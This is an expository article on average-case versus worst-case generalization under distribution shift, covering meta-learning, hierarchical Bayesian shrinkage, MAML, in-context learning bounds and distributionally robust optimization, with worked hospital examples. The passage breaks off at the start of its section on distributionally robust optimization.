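# Average-case and worst-case generalization under distribution shift

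## Two goals for a model that will meet unfamiliar data

In statistics and machine learning, *distribution shift* is a difference between the probability distribution of a model's training data and that of the data it is later used on. It usually lowers the model's accuracy. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an image classifier that learned to recognize chairs and bikes from photographs and does worse on paintings of them.

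Some researchers aim for good performance on the shifted data that are likely to occur. Their methods include meta-learning, which trains a model on many related tasks so that it performs well on the next one, and hierarchical Bayesian modeling, which treats the parameters of each setting as draws from a common distribution. Other researchers seek a guarantee for the worst distribution in a stated set, and their best-known method is distributionally robust optimization (DRO). Researchers with different goals can choose different models even when they agree on how well each model performs in each setting, so more data will not always settle which model to use.

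### Source, target and what can change between them

The *source* is the distribution that supplies the training data, and the *target* is the distribution on which people use the model. An *environment* is one setting with its own data distribution: a hospital, a US state, a single camera in a wildlife survey. (Many papers say "domain" instead, and papers on meta-learning say "task".) The model itself is a predictor $f$, which turns inputs $X$, such as a patient's laboratory results, into a guess about an outcome $Y$, such as whether the patient's kidneys will fail. A loss function $\ell$ scores each guess. The *risk* of the predictor in environment $e$ is its expected loss there:

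$$R_e(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P_e}\,[\ell(f(X),Y)]$$

If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the risk is the error rate.

Nobody has the whole distribution, so nobody can compute a risk exactly. Ordinary training instead picks the predictor with the lowest mean loss on the $n$ training cases, $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \ell(f(x_i),y_i)$, which is called *empirical risk minimization* (ERM). It works because, with enough training cases for the flexibility of the model, the mean loss on the sample comes close to the risk on further cases from the same distribution. This reasoning no longer holds when the target distribution differs from the source. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, write that methods like ERM offer "no protection against this mismatch". They are referring to guarantees, and an ERM model may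 still do well on shifted data. How often it does is an empirical question.

Shifts come in two basic kinds. In a *covariate shift*, the distribution of the inputs changes but the relation between inputs and outcome stays the same. This happens, for example, when a hospital has older patients, provided that any given combination of age and symptoms carries the same risk there as elsewhere. In a *conditional shift*, the relation between inputs and outcome changes, so the same patient record implies a different risk.

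A shift can change both the mix of inputs and their relation to the outcome. Duan, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts*, describe a large US e-commerce company that wanted to predict which new customers would not buy again within a year. Its model was trained on customers who first bought between January and September 2012. In October 2012 the company launched a "buy one, get two free" promotion, whereas its earlier discounts had never exceeded 20 percent. The promotion brought in a different mix of customers, which is a covariate shift. Large email discounts had also been associated with a higher chance of losing the customer, but after the promotion they were associated with a lower one. On the later customers, a neural network's AUROC fell from 0.729 to 0.676. (AUROC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case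 above a random negative one; random guessing scores 0.5.) A model built from decision trees had a similar drop.

The data needed to correct for a shift depend on the kind of shift. *Beyond Reweighting* (Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler, 2024) explains that under covariate shift alone, an analyst can correct for it by reweighting the source data so that the kinds of cases more common in the target count for more. This requires inputs from the target but no outcomes. A conditional shift can be detected only from outcomes, and the e-commerce company had to wait a year for those.

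### A mean over targets, or a maximum

If developers knew the target and had data from it, they could aim for low risk there and be done. The two goals exist because at training time they do not. Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022), in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, set them out one after the other. In slightly adapted notation they are

$$\text{average case:}\quad \min_f\; \mathbb{E}_{e\sim Q}\,[R_e(f)] \qquad\qquad \text{worst case:}\quad \min_f\; \max_{e\in\,\mathcal{U}}\, R_e(f)$$

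The $Q$ on the left is a *meta-distribution*, a probability distribution over environments from which the training environments and the eventual target are all assumed to come. For a medical imaging system, Eastwood and colleagues suggest, $Q$ could be a distribution over candidate hospitals, or over the changes a hospital might make to its setup. The $\mathcal{U}$ on the right is an *ambiguity set*, the set of target distributions the method is meant to protect against. Its members, the *admissible targets*, have no probabilities attached, so they all count fully, and distributions outside the set don't count at all.

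ERM minimizes average loss over cases from the source, whereas the average-case goal also averages over the places where the model might be used. *Finding lost DG* (Li, Gouk and Hospedales, 2022) explains that testing on new patients from the hospitals that supplied the training data therefore gives an overly optimistic estimate of the mean over $Q$, and that an unbiased estimate requires holding out whole hospitals. High accuracy on held-out source data is thus not enough to show that a model meets the average-case goal. The review *Artificial intelligence models for predicting acute kidney injury* reports that AUROC often dropped by nearly 0.05 to 0.1 when researchers tested their intensive-care models on patients from elsewhere, and that over two-thirds of the studies had not run such a test.

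Testing a model in one new hospital is also not enough to show that it meets the worst-case goal. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) defines the aim as low risk in the worst of all possible environments, but notes that researchers typically evaluate a method on some unseen test environment. The risk in one environment is a noisy estimate of the mean risk across environments, but only a lower bound on the maximum, since the risk may be higher in another possible environment.

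### Five hospitals

Suppose a model will be used at one of five equally likely hospitals, and two predictors are available with the following error rates, in percent.

| Predictor | Hospital 1 | Hospital 2 | Hospital 3 | Hospital 4 | Hospital 5 | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 40 | 12 | 40 |
| B | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |

Predictor A has the lower mean error, 12 percent against 15, and B has the lower maximum, 15 percent against 40. The better predictor therefore depends on the goal, even though every error in the table is known. A developer who had collected data only in the first four hospitals would have measured an error of 5 percent for A on held-out patients and would have had no reason to consider B.

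B works like insurance, a comparison Duan and colleagues use for robust training in general. It makes ten more errors per hundred patients than A in four hospitals and twenty-five fewer in the fifth. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how likely the fifth hospital is. If its probability is $p$ and the others share the rest, A's mean error is $5 + 35p$ percent, which exceeds B's 15 percent when $p$ is above $2/7$, or about 29 percent. At the stated 20 percent, A has the lower mean error. Someone who thought hospitals of the fifth type made up a third of the market would choose B on average-case grounds.

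### What the user supplies, and what stays exposed

The average-case goal thus requires a $Q$ that the user can believe. Eastwood and colleagues concede that $Q$ is often unknown. The training environments are the main evidence about it, and they are seldom a random sample. For example, hospitals that share their records may well differ from hospitals that do not. Even with a correct $Q$, a predictor can do badly in some environments, because a low mean can include a 40. In 2022 Eastwood and colleagues wrote that predictors with good average performance "provably lack robustness". *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) has a nearly identical passage, but says they "can lack robustness". The later wording is better because a predictor with a low mean need not fail badly anywhere, although minimizing the mean does little to prevent such failures when the bad environments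 have little weight.

For the worst-case goal, the user has to supply a believable set of environments. Eastwood and colleagues point out that the problem has no solution without some restriction on how the environments may differ. A common choice is to include all distributions within some distance, called the radius, of the source. Li, Mao and colleagues note that a small radius may exclude the true target, while a large one makes the method guard against so much that ordinary performance suffers. In the hospital example, a user who leaves the fifth hospital out of the set will find that A has the lower maximum, 5 against 15, and will get no warning of A's 40 at the fifth.

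A set that is too large causes a different problem. In *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization*, Kurtz and van Parys (2026) give the example of a company choosing where to build a hub, when the cost of serving customers grows with the square of their distance from it. If the company trusts its data, it builds at the customers' mean location. As the set's radius grows, the best site moves. Once the set contains every possible distribution of customers over the region, the best site is the region's geometric center, regardless of where the customers in the data live. The guarantee still holds, but for a large region the guaranteed cost is so high that they call it vacuous.

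The worst-case criterion also gives no weight to errors below the maximum. A third predictor with errors of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 15 percent would tie with B, although no hospital would prefer B.

A predictor's maximum risk may also be high because one environment is hard for every predictor, in which case the maximum is little help in choosing between them. *Regret* corrects for this by subtracting the lowest risk attainable in an environment from the predictor's risk there. Kurtz and van Parys trace the idea to Savage, who in 1951 proposed minimizing the largest regret in response to the apparent conservatism of the worst-case rule that Wald had advocated in 1945.

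Agarwal and Zhang (2022) show with a small example in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* that the two rules can lead to different choices. The task is to guess a number, with squared error as the loss. In one environment the number is always 0.1, and in the other it is 0 or 1 with equal chance. The only allowed guesses are 0.3 and 0.6.

| Guess | Risk, steady environment | Risk, coin-flip environment | Largest risk | Largest regret |
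|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

The worst-case rule selects 0.6, for a gain of 0.03 in an environment where 0.25 of the risk is noise that no guess can remove. The regret rule selects 0.3. Agarwal and Zhang do not conclude that regret is always the better measure, and they construct another case in which minimizing worst-case risk leads to what they consider the right choice. Kurtz and van Parys add that a decision with minimal regret can protect less against the worst case than trusting the original prediction. In the hospital example, with A and B as the only candidates, switching to regret still favors B, whose largest regret is 10 points compared with 25 for A. Switching to regret never changes the ranking by means, because it subtracts the same amount from every predictor's score.

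### When each goal is the natural one

Which goal matters more depends largely on whether a mistake can be undone. Paul Christiano, in the essay *Low-stakes alignment*, calls a situation low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much and developers can retrain the system before the damage adds up. When the inputs change, the system does badly until the developers train it on the new data. Christiano expresses the aim as a bound. Over $T$ decisions, the total shortfall against a system that behaves as intended should be of order $\rho k\sqrt{T}$, where $\rho$ is the most harm one decision can do and $k$ is the delay before new data can influence the model. The shortfall per decision then shrinks toward zero as $T$ grows. (The standard proof covers only convex losses; for neural networks Christiano's argument is heuristic.) The bound is useful only if $\rho k$, roughly the harm possible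 before retraining, is small compared with everything at stake. The e-commerce company arguably met that condition. Its delay was a year, but a single mistake only misdirected a discount or lost a customer, and for errors like these average performance is what matters.

If an error is irreversible, there may be no later decisions to average over. For this reason, Navaie (2026) argues in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* that safety research has to bound the worst outcomes, while mainstream AI research reports averages that can conceal rare and severe failures. In principle, a mean can account for disasters if the loss function weights them heavily enough, but in practice the user has to estimate the mean from a sample. A failure that occurs once in 10,000 cases will be absent from a test of 5,000 about three times in five, and the estimate will then leave it out, however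 heavily the loss function weights it. The engineering precedents for bounding the worst outcomes still allow some chance of failure. Navaie's example from commercial aviation is a design target of less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours, which is a limit on a probability.

Deliberate attacks strengthen the case for the worst-case goal because they make $Q$ unreliable. An input that turns up once in a million ordinary uses may be the only input an attacker sends after discovering that it works. *Assured autonomy* (2025) therefore treats safety as a game in which the designer chooses a policy and an adversary then chooses the most damaging shift within a credible set.

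But most shifts are not caused by an adversary. In *Out-of-distribution generalization under random, dense distributional shifts*, Jeong and Rothenhäusler (2025) consider research teams that follow the same protocol but collect different data because of many small, unintended deviations. They think worst-case methods may be too conservative for many such applications.

Many applications fall between these extremes and suit intermediate objectives, such as low risk with a stated probability over draws from $Q$. Duan and colleagues advise researchers to report both average and worst-case results, which takes little extra work and doesn't commit them to either goal. In their data on deaths in intensive care, ERM models, each tested on a US region absent from its training data, had an average AUROC of 0.852, but the worst-case result, in the Northeast, was 0.819.

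Evidence on how well the two goals work comes from theorems, experiments with constructed shifts, benchmarks of natural shifts, studies repeated at many sites, and deliberate searches for a trained model's failures. In one benchmark of natural shifts, a collection of tabular data, *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) found conditional shift to be the most prevalent kind. The studies repeated at many sites include the 680 that Jin and colleagues analyzed.

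## Theory of the average case: meta-learning and hierarchical Bayes

Theorists of the average case usually assume that the training environments and the target are all random draws from the meta-distribution $Q$. Sampling has two levels, with $M$ training environments drawn from $Q$ and $n$ cases drawn from each environment's own distribution. The user may also have $k$ cases from the target, sometimes without outcomes.

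### Why the number of environments matters

Suppose an analyst wants to know the average length of a hospital stay. The hospitals' own averages vary around 10 days with a variance of 4, and within each hospital the stays of individual patients have a variance of 100. If the analyst uses $M$ hospitals with $n$ patients each, the estimate of the overall average has an error variance of

$$\frac{1}{M}\left(4+\frac{100}{n}\right).$$

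With 100 patients from each of five hospitals, the error variance is 1. Increasing this to a million patients per hospital reduces the variance only to 0.8, because five hospitals are still five draws from $Q$. Keeping the total at 500 patients but sampling ten from each of fifty hospitals reduces it to 0.28.

Baxter (2011), in *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning*, a paper that first appeared in 2000, proved a much more general result of this kind. In Baxter's model the algorithm first chooses a *hypothesis space* $\mathcal{H}$, the set of predictors among which it will later search when it meets a new task. Someone building a recognizer for handwritten characters might, for example, remove small rotations from every image before doing anything else. That restricts the search in a way that helps with all characters, including ones the recognizer has not met yet. The best hypothesis space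 is the one with the lowest value of

$$\mathrm{er}_Q(\mathcal{H})=\mathbb{E}_{e\sim Q}\Big[\min_{f\in\mathcal{H}}R_e(f)\Big].$$

In meta-learning, the minimum over predictors is inside the mean over environments, since each environment may get its own predictor. The plain average-case objective takes the minimum outside the mean, so it must use one predictor for all environments. Much of what meta-learning can gain comes from this difference, but only users with some data from the target environment can get that gain.

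Baxter's theorem gives values of $M$ and $n$ that are large enough for $\mathrm{er}_Q(\mathcal{H})$ to exceed the average training loss by at most $\varepsilon$, with probability at least $1-\delta$, whichever hypothesis space the algorithm picks. Both numbers have to be large, and no value of $n$ makes up for a small $M$. If losses lie between 0 and 1, the condition on environments is

$$M\;\ge\;\frac{256}{\varepsilon^2}\,\log\frac{8C}{\delta},$$

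where $C$ measures how many substantially different hypothesis spaces are on offer. With $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$ this comes to about 130,000 environments even when $C$ is 1. That many are sufficient, not necessary, and nobody should plan a study around the figure. *Provable Data Scaling Law for Meta Learning via Complexity Minimization* (2026) notes that bounds of this type tend to be loose for deep learning and meta-learning.

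How the requirements scale is more informative. Baxter considers neural networks that share a set of features across tasks. If learning one task takes about $a$ cases when the right features are already known, and $b$ measures the complexity of the possible features, then learning $M$ tasks together takes on the order of $a+b/M$ cases per task. With $a=100$ and $b=10{,}000$, a single task would need roughly 10,100 cases, and 100 related tasks would need roughly 200 each.

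A low mean risk also limits how often a new environment has a high risk. By Markov's inequality, the share of environments whose risk is at least $\gamma$ is at most the mean risk divided by $\gamma$. Predictor A in the five-hospital example had a mean error of 12 percent, so at most 30 percent of hospitals could have had an error of 40 percent or more (the actual share was 20 percent). But the inequality doesn't limit how high the risk is in those environments.

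### Targets without outcomes

Often the user has inputs from the target but no outcomes. Blanchard, Deshmukh and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Generalization by Marginal Transfer Learning*, give an example from blood diagnostics. A flow cytometer measures several properties of each cell in a patient's sample, and a pathologist then marks the cells of a certain type. The distributions differ from patient to patient, so each patient is an environment. The pathologist can still identify the cells without any labels by looking at scatter plots of the whole sample.

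Their method imitates this. It learns, from patients whose cells an expert has already marked, a predictor with two inputs: the cell, and the distribution of all cells in that patient's sample. For a bounded loss and suitably smooth predictors, the gap between the average training loss and the mean risk over $Q$ is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, at most of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log M+\log(1/\delta)}{n}}\;+\;\frac{1+\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)}}{\sqrt{M}}.$$

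Measuring more cells per patient shrinks only the part that contains $n$. Halving the other part requires four times as many patients. *Learning to Infer* (2026) obtains a faster rate for training with squared error, of order $1/M$ up to complexity factors, because the variance of the excess loss shrinks along with its mean. This rate also depends on the number of independent tasks, not the number of cases within them.

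Even unlimited data may not be enough without outcomes from the target environment. Blanchard and colleagues prove that the ideal predictor of this kind matches the best possible one in almost every environment if the distribution of inputs determines how outcomes depend on inputs. If two environments have the same input distribution but different outcomes, the method cannot tell them apart. The e-commerce company's promotion falls between these cases. It changed the mix of customers, so the shift was partly visible in the inputs, but no earlier period had a similar promotion from which a model could have learned how that change related to outcomes.

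### Shrinkage, with numbers

Hierarchical Bayes states its assumptions about $Q$ explicitly. To return to the lengths of stay, suppose a new hospital reports an average of 16 days for its first 25 patients. The sampling variance of that average is $100/25=4$. The hospitals' true averages have a mean of 10 and a variance of 4, as before, and to keep the arithmetic simple let both distributions be normal. The Bayesian estimate of the new hospital's true average is

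$$10+\frac{4}{4+4}\,(16-10)=13.$$

The Bayes estimate lies halfway between the population mean and the observed average because the variance between hospitals equals the sampling variance. Statisticians call this *shrinkage*, or partial pooling. Averaged over hospitals drawn from $Q$, the estimate has a mean squared error of 2, the lowest any estimator can achieve, compared with 4 for the observed average alone.

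The error of the shrunken estimate varies widely between hospitals. If a hospital's true average lies $d$ days from the population mean, shrinkage introduces a bias of $d/2$ but cuts the variance from 4 to 1, so the mean squared error is $1+d^2/4$.

| Distance from the population mean (days) | Error with pooling | Error without pooling | Share of hospitals farther out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4 | 100% |
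| 2 | 2 | 4 | 32% |
| 3.46 | 4 | 4 | 8% |
| 8 | 17 | 4 | 0.006% |

Pooling therefore loses in the roughly 8 percent of hospitals that are more than about 3.5 days from the mean, and it loses badly at 8 days. Hospitals as extreme as that barely affect the average because, under a normal $Q$, only about one in 16,000 is that far from the mean. However, this figure comes from the assumed shape of the distribution, and data from fifty hospitals could hardly confirm it.

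### MAML: learning where to start

The analyst in this example knew the population mean and variance, but nobody can write down a comparable prior for the parameters of a large neural network. Model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), which Finn, Abbeel and Levine introduced in 2017, instead learns initial parameters $\theta$ from which a little ordinary training on a new task yields a good predictor.

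1. Draw a batch of training tasks, and split the cases of each task into a support set and a query set.
2. *Inner update.* For each task $i$, start from $\theta$ and take one or a few gradient steps on the support set. With a single step of size $\alpha$ the adapted parameters are $\phi_i=\theta-\alpha\nabla L_i^{\text{support}}(\theta)$.
3. Compute the loss of each adapted predictor on its task's query set.
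4. *Outer update.* Change the starting point so as to reduce those losses: $\theta\leftarrow\theta-\beta\,\nabla_\theta\sum_i L_i^{\text{query}}(\phi_i)$.
5. Repeat with new tasks. On the target, run only the inner update, using the $k$ labelled cases available.

The outer update changes $\theta$ to reduce the loss after adaptation, so a good $\theta$ may predict poorly on every task before adaptation. Computing the outer gradient requires differentiating through the inner update, which introduces second derivatives of the loss.

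In the hospital example, let the loss be half the squared distance between the estimate and a patient's stay, and start at $\theta=10$. The support patients average 16 days, so one inner step of size 0.5 gives $\phi=13$. If the query set, 25 other patients at the same hospital, averages 14 days, the estimate is one day too low. Raising $\theta$ by one day raises $\phi$ by half a day, so the outer gradient is $-0.5$, and an outer step of size 0.1 moves $\theta$ to 10.05. Over many hospitals, $\theta$ settles near the population mean.

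The inner update gave the same answer as Bayes because MAML can be recast as inference in a hierarchical Bayesian model, as Grant and colleagues did in 2018. *Theoretical bounds on estimation error for meta-learning* (Lucas, Ren and colleagues, 2020) builds its analysis on this interpretation. A few gradient steps from $\theta$ stop short of the parameters that best fit the support set, much as a prior centered on $\theta$ would keep the estimate closer to $\theta$. For linear models with squared error, the match is exact, and the number and size of the steps determine the width of the implied prior. One step of size 0.5 corresponds to a between-hospital variance of 4. A second step would move the estimate to 14.5, the Bayesian answer for a variance of 12.

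In this reading, the outer update fits the center of the prior to data from many tasks, which is known as empirical Bayes. The correspondence is only approximate for neural networks, but it still helps explain a limit of MAML. With few steps and few cases, MAML will do about as badly on a very unusual task as shrinkage does on the hospital 8 days out.

### Adaptive risk minimization

MAML needs labelled examples from the target. *Adaptive Risk Minimization* (Zhang, Marklund and colleagues, 2021) applies the same idea when only unlabelled inputs are available. In its motivating example, handwriting recognition, one person's "2" written with a loop can look just like another person's "a", and a single image isn't enough to tell which it is. A batch of 50 unlabelled images from the same writer may be enough, because it shows how that person writes other characters.

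Their model has two parts, a predictor with parameters $\theta$ and an adaptation module that computes adjusted parameters $\theta'$ from $\theta$ and a batch of inputs. Each training step picks an environment uniformly at random and draws a batch of labelled examples from it. The adaptation module computes $\theta'$ without seeing the labels. The predictor then uses $\theta'$ to predict them, and the gradient of the loss updates both parts. Because the adaptation module never needs labels as input, it can run unchanged on a target batch. Uniform sampling makes the training objective a mean over environments.

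Zhang and colleagues try three adaptation modules. In the first, a small network turns each input into a vector, and the predictor receives the average of these vectors as an extra input. The second uses batch normalization, a common layer that rescales a network's internal signals by their mean and variance. The network trains on batches that each come from a single environment, then recomputes the mean and variance from the target batch. The third, which is closest to MAML, takes a gradient step on a learned loss function that scores the predictor's outputs without using the true outcomes.

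The theoretical support for all this comes from a result by Blanchard and colleagues, which has the same limit. Zhang and colleagues point out that the condition fails in standard few-shot learning tests, where two tasks can contain identical images with swapped labels.

### What no meta-learner can do

Baxter's theorem and its successors give amounts of data that are enough. Lucas and colleagues ask how much is necessary, whatever the algorithm. They suppose that the environment contains $J$ possible tasks whose parameters are well separated, at least $2\delta$ apart, although their data look alike. A number $\alpha$ limits how much a single case can reveal, on average, about which of two tasks it came from (technically, it is a bound on their Kullback–Leibler divergence). The learner gets $n$ cases from each of $M$ tasks and $k$ cases from a new one, whose parameters it has to estimate.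 If the training tasks do not cover the environment, the worst-case risk is at least

$$\psi(\delta)\;\frac{\log_2(J-M)-k\alpha-1}{\log_2 J},$$

where $\psi(\delta)$ is the loss from an error of size $\delta$. The number of cases per training task, $n$, does not appear. Take $J=1024$ and $k\alpha=1$. With no training tasks at all, the bound is 80 percent of $\psi(\delta)$. After unlimited data on 512 of the tasks it is still 70 percent, since knowing half of the tasks perfectly only rules out half of the candidates for the new one.

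This limit concerns the hardest case, but its proof replaces the maximum with an average over the tasks in random order. The same limit therefore holds for the mean risk when all $J$ tasks are equally likely and none repeats.

For linear regression with $d$ parameters, Lucas and colleagues derive a lower bound in which one case from the target counts for as much as $2^d$ cases from training tasks, or 1,024 when $d$ is 10. They concede that their assumption about how tasks are related is weak and that the bounds may be too pessimistic. Their results are less pessimistic for the hierarchical normal model, where tasks are related in a more useful way. Adding training data helps most in that model when the target's cases are noisy compared with the variation between tasks. But with $k$ fixed, adding training data doesn't bring their bound on the error down to zero.

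In the length-of-stay example, once the population mean is known exactly, the prior provides as much information as $100/4=25$ patients from the new hospital. Data from more hospitals cannot raise that figure, because they carry no information about how the new hospital deviates from the rest.

### When the prior is wrong

So far the assumed $Q$ has been the true one. Suppose the analyst still uses a between-hospital variance of 4, but the real variance is 16. The average error of the pooled estimate is then $1+16/4=5$, compared with 4 without pooling and 3.2 for pooling with the correct variance. In this example, pooling does harm on average only if the true variance exceeds 12, three times the assumed value. If the variance of 4 is correct but the assumed population mean is wrong, pooling does harm on average once the mean is off by more than about 2.8 days.

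One protection is a prior with heavier tails. Huggins and Tenenbaum (2015), in *Risk and Regret of Hierarchical Bayesian Learners*, bound the extra loss of a Bayesian learner compared with someone who had known the best parameters from the start. Under a normal prior, the bound grows with the square of the distance between those parameters and the prior's center. Under a Student $t$ prior, which is what results from treating the normal prior's variance as uncertain too, it grows only with the logarithm. For one parameter and a prior scale of 2, the part of the bound that depends on distance looks like this:

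| Distance from the prior's center | Normal prior | Student $t$ prior, one degree of freedom |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 8 | 8 | 2.8 |
| 20 | 50 | 4.6 |

The heavy-tailed prior gives a slightly worse bound for ordinary environments and a much better one for strange environments. Huggins and Tenenbaum also show that sharing information between tasks improves the bound when the tasks' best parameters are similar, or at least not surprising under the prior. They were partly trying to explain why sharing information between object categories made an image classifier more accurate on most categories but less accurate on some, such as "umbrella", that resemble few others.

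A wrong prior can do more damage when the learner also chooses which data to collect. Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, give the example of a news site recommending articles to a new user. The site learns only about the articles it shows. *Thompson sampling* is a popular method for such problems. At each step it draws one possible set of average rewards from its current beliefs, picks the option that is best under that draw, observes the reward and updates. Let $\varepsilon$ be the total variation distance between the true prior and the one in use, which is the largest disagreement between them about the probability of any event. Over $H$ steps, the wrong prior costs at most

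$$2H^2\varepsilon B$$

in expected total reward, where $B$ is the range of the average rewards. With $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $B=1$, a site that makes ten recommendations loses at most 2 out of a possible 10. From 50 recommendations on, the bound is no smaller than the largest possible total and so has no content.

One factor of $H$ arises because each step is another chance for the two priors to lead to different choices, after which the learner has different data. The other arises because a single different choice can affect the rewards of the whole sequence. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that this bound cannot be improved in general, because some pairs of priors produce a loss of order $H^2\varepsilon$ when there are many more options than steps and $\varepsilon$ is small enough.

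The choice of prior matters when data are scarce, as on a news site that may get only a few tries before the user leaves. The classical argument that data eventually overwhelm any prior that gives the truth some probability doesn't help there. The bound also doesn't cover every Bayesian method. For example, an algorithm that picks a certain option whenever the prior gives it any chance of being the best can change its behavior completely after a tiny change in the prior.

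### Models pretrained on many tasks

Much recent theory concerns *in-context learning*, in which a pretrained model receives a few solved examples of a task along with a new question and answers it without any change to its parameters. *Towards Context-Aware Domain Generalization* (2023) describes this as the labelled counterpart of Blanchard and colleagues' approach, which uses unlabelled inputs as context. In-context learning is closely linked to hierarchical Bayes, because if pretraining draws tasks from $Q$ and minimizes the mean loss, the best possible model gives the Bayesian prediction with $Q$ as its prior. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that for linear tasks with normal noise, this prediction is ridge regression, a standard method that shrinks coefficients toward zero, more strongly when the data are noisy or the prior is narrow. Transformers, the networks behind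 current language models, can come close to the Bayesian prediction in practice. In *Universal priors* (2026), a transformer pretrained on simulated problems nearly reproduced the exact hierarchical Bayes estimator in cases simple enough to compute it.

A change in the mix of tasks after pretraining is therefore a wrong prior, and the question is again what it costs. Let $Q'$ be the new meta-distribution. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework for In-Context Learning with Causal and Masked Language Models*, bound the excess risk under $Q'$, up to constants, by

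$$M^{-1/s}+n^{-1/d}+k^{-1/d}+n^{-1}+W(Q,Q').$$

Here $d$ is the combined dimension of inputs and outputs, $s$ measures how varied the tasks are, and $W$ is a Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far one would have to move probability, on average, to turn the distribution of pretraining tasks into that of the new ones. If $s$ is 4, halving the first term takes 16 times as many tasks. More pretraining changes neither the term in $k$, which depends only on the number of examples in the prompt, nor the distance between the task distributions.

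The bound also suggests how to divide a fixed number of pretraining cases among tasks. For $s=4$, $d=2$ and a million cases, the best split is on the order of 10,000 tasks with 100 cases each. The shift term covers every $Q'$ within a given distance, so it is a worst-case bound one level up. Its constant depends on how sharply the model's predictions can change with the prompt, which could make the bound very loose for a large network.

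Ma, Wang and Samworth (2025), in *Optimal In-context Adaptivity and Distributional Robustness of Transformers*, reach a more optimistic conclusion with a different measure of distance. In their bound, the excess squared error under $Q'$ is at most

$$4b\sqrt{\big(\chi^2(Q',Q)+1\big)\,\mathcal{E}}\;+\;2\,\mathbb{E}_{Q'}\big[(\text{Bayesian prediction}-\text{truth})^2\big],$$

where $b$ limits the size of the function to be learned and $\mathcal{E}$ is the amount by which the transformer falls short of the ideal Bayesian predictor on the pretraining tasks. The chi-squared divergence $\chi^2$ is large when tasks that were rare in pretraining become common. If a kind of task that made up 1 percent of pretraining makes up all of the later use, $\chi^2+1$ is 100 and the square-root term is ten times as large as without a shift. Developers can offset that with a larger model and more pretraining,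 which reduce $\mathcal{E}$. For the regression problems that Ma and colleagues study, the other term shrinks at the best possible rate as the prompt gets longer, for every task the pretraining distribution can produce. Even an estimator that knew $Q'$ could not achieve a faster rate.

The theorem concerns how fast the error shrinks as data accumulate, so it is compatible with the result for the hospital 8 days from the mean, where the Bayesian estimate had an error of 17 against 4 without pooling. With ten times as many patients, the errors in that hospital are 0.86 and 0.40, and with a hundred times as many they are 0.045 and 0.040. The prior's influence fades as data from the target accumulate, but a short prompt may contain too little data for this to happen.

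*Tabular Foundation Models for Weighted Regression and Classification* (2026) proves that a change in the task distribution multiplies the error by at most a constant $\kappa$, provided that pretraining covers the new tasks. Such models train on synthetic tasks, and their developers can generate as many as they like, which removes the shortage of environments that dominates the bounds of Baxter and of Blanchard and colleagues. However, the synthetic tasks may not resemble real ones, and generating more of the same kind doesn't make them more realistic.

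For tasks that pretraining could never have produced, $\chi^2$ is infinite and the guarantee of Ma and colleagues no longer applies, but models do not necessarily fail on these tasks. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, trained transformers on linear functions and found that, as the pretraining tasks became more diverse, the models switched from a solution that worked only for tasks similar to the pretraining tasks to one that worked for all linear functions. According to *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026), earlier work on linear regression had found a similar threshold in task diversity. Below it, models behaved as if they were choosing among their training tasks, and above it they approached ridge regression.

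These are simple families in which "all tasks" has a clear meaning. For language models, *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (Tong, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) shows, under its assumptions, that enough examples in the prompt can outweigh an instruction in an unfamiliar form. Its account of unfamiliar tasks is more limited because it requires a plan that breaks the task into subtasks that pretraining covered.

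Developers who expect a shift can also choose pretraining tasks to prepare for it. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025) finds the same kind of trade-off as Huggins and Tenenbaum. Heavier tails in the pretraining distribution help the model identify the right task after a shift, but they make generalization worse when pretraining data are limited. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) shows that even when a developer knows the future task distribution, pretraining on it is not always best, at least for a simplified transformer that learns linear regression. This model cannot carry out the ideal Bayesian calculation, and a different mix of tasks may bring it closer to a good procedure.

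The theorems that treat pretraining as a prior require the model to behave at least approximately like a Bayesian, so it is uncertain how far these results apply to a given large model. *Learning Source Structure* (2026) warns that a good average loss does not by itself show that a model behaves this way. It cites earlier studies in which transformers tracked Bayesian predictors on the families of functions they had trained on but diverged from them on other functions, and in which language models violated a condition that any Bayesian predictor must satisfy.

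## Theory of the worst case: distributionally robust optimization

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) needs only an ambiguity set $\mathcal{U}$, not a meta-distribution. Its training is a game in which the learner picks a predictor, and then an imaginary adversary who knows the predictor picks the distribution in $\mathcal{U}$ on which the predictor's risk is highest. DRO methods differ mainly in their ambiguity sets, which determine how the adversary may change the data.

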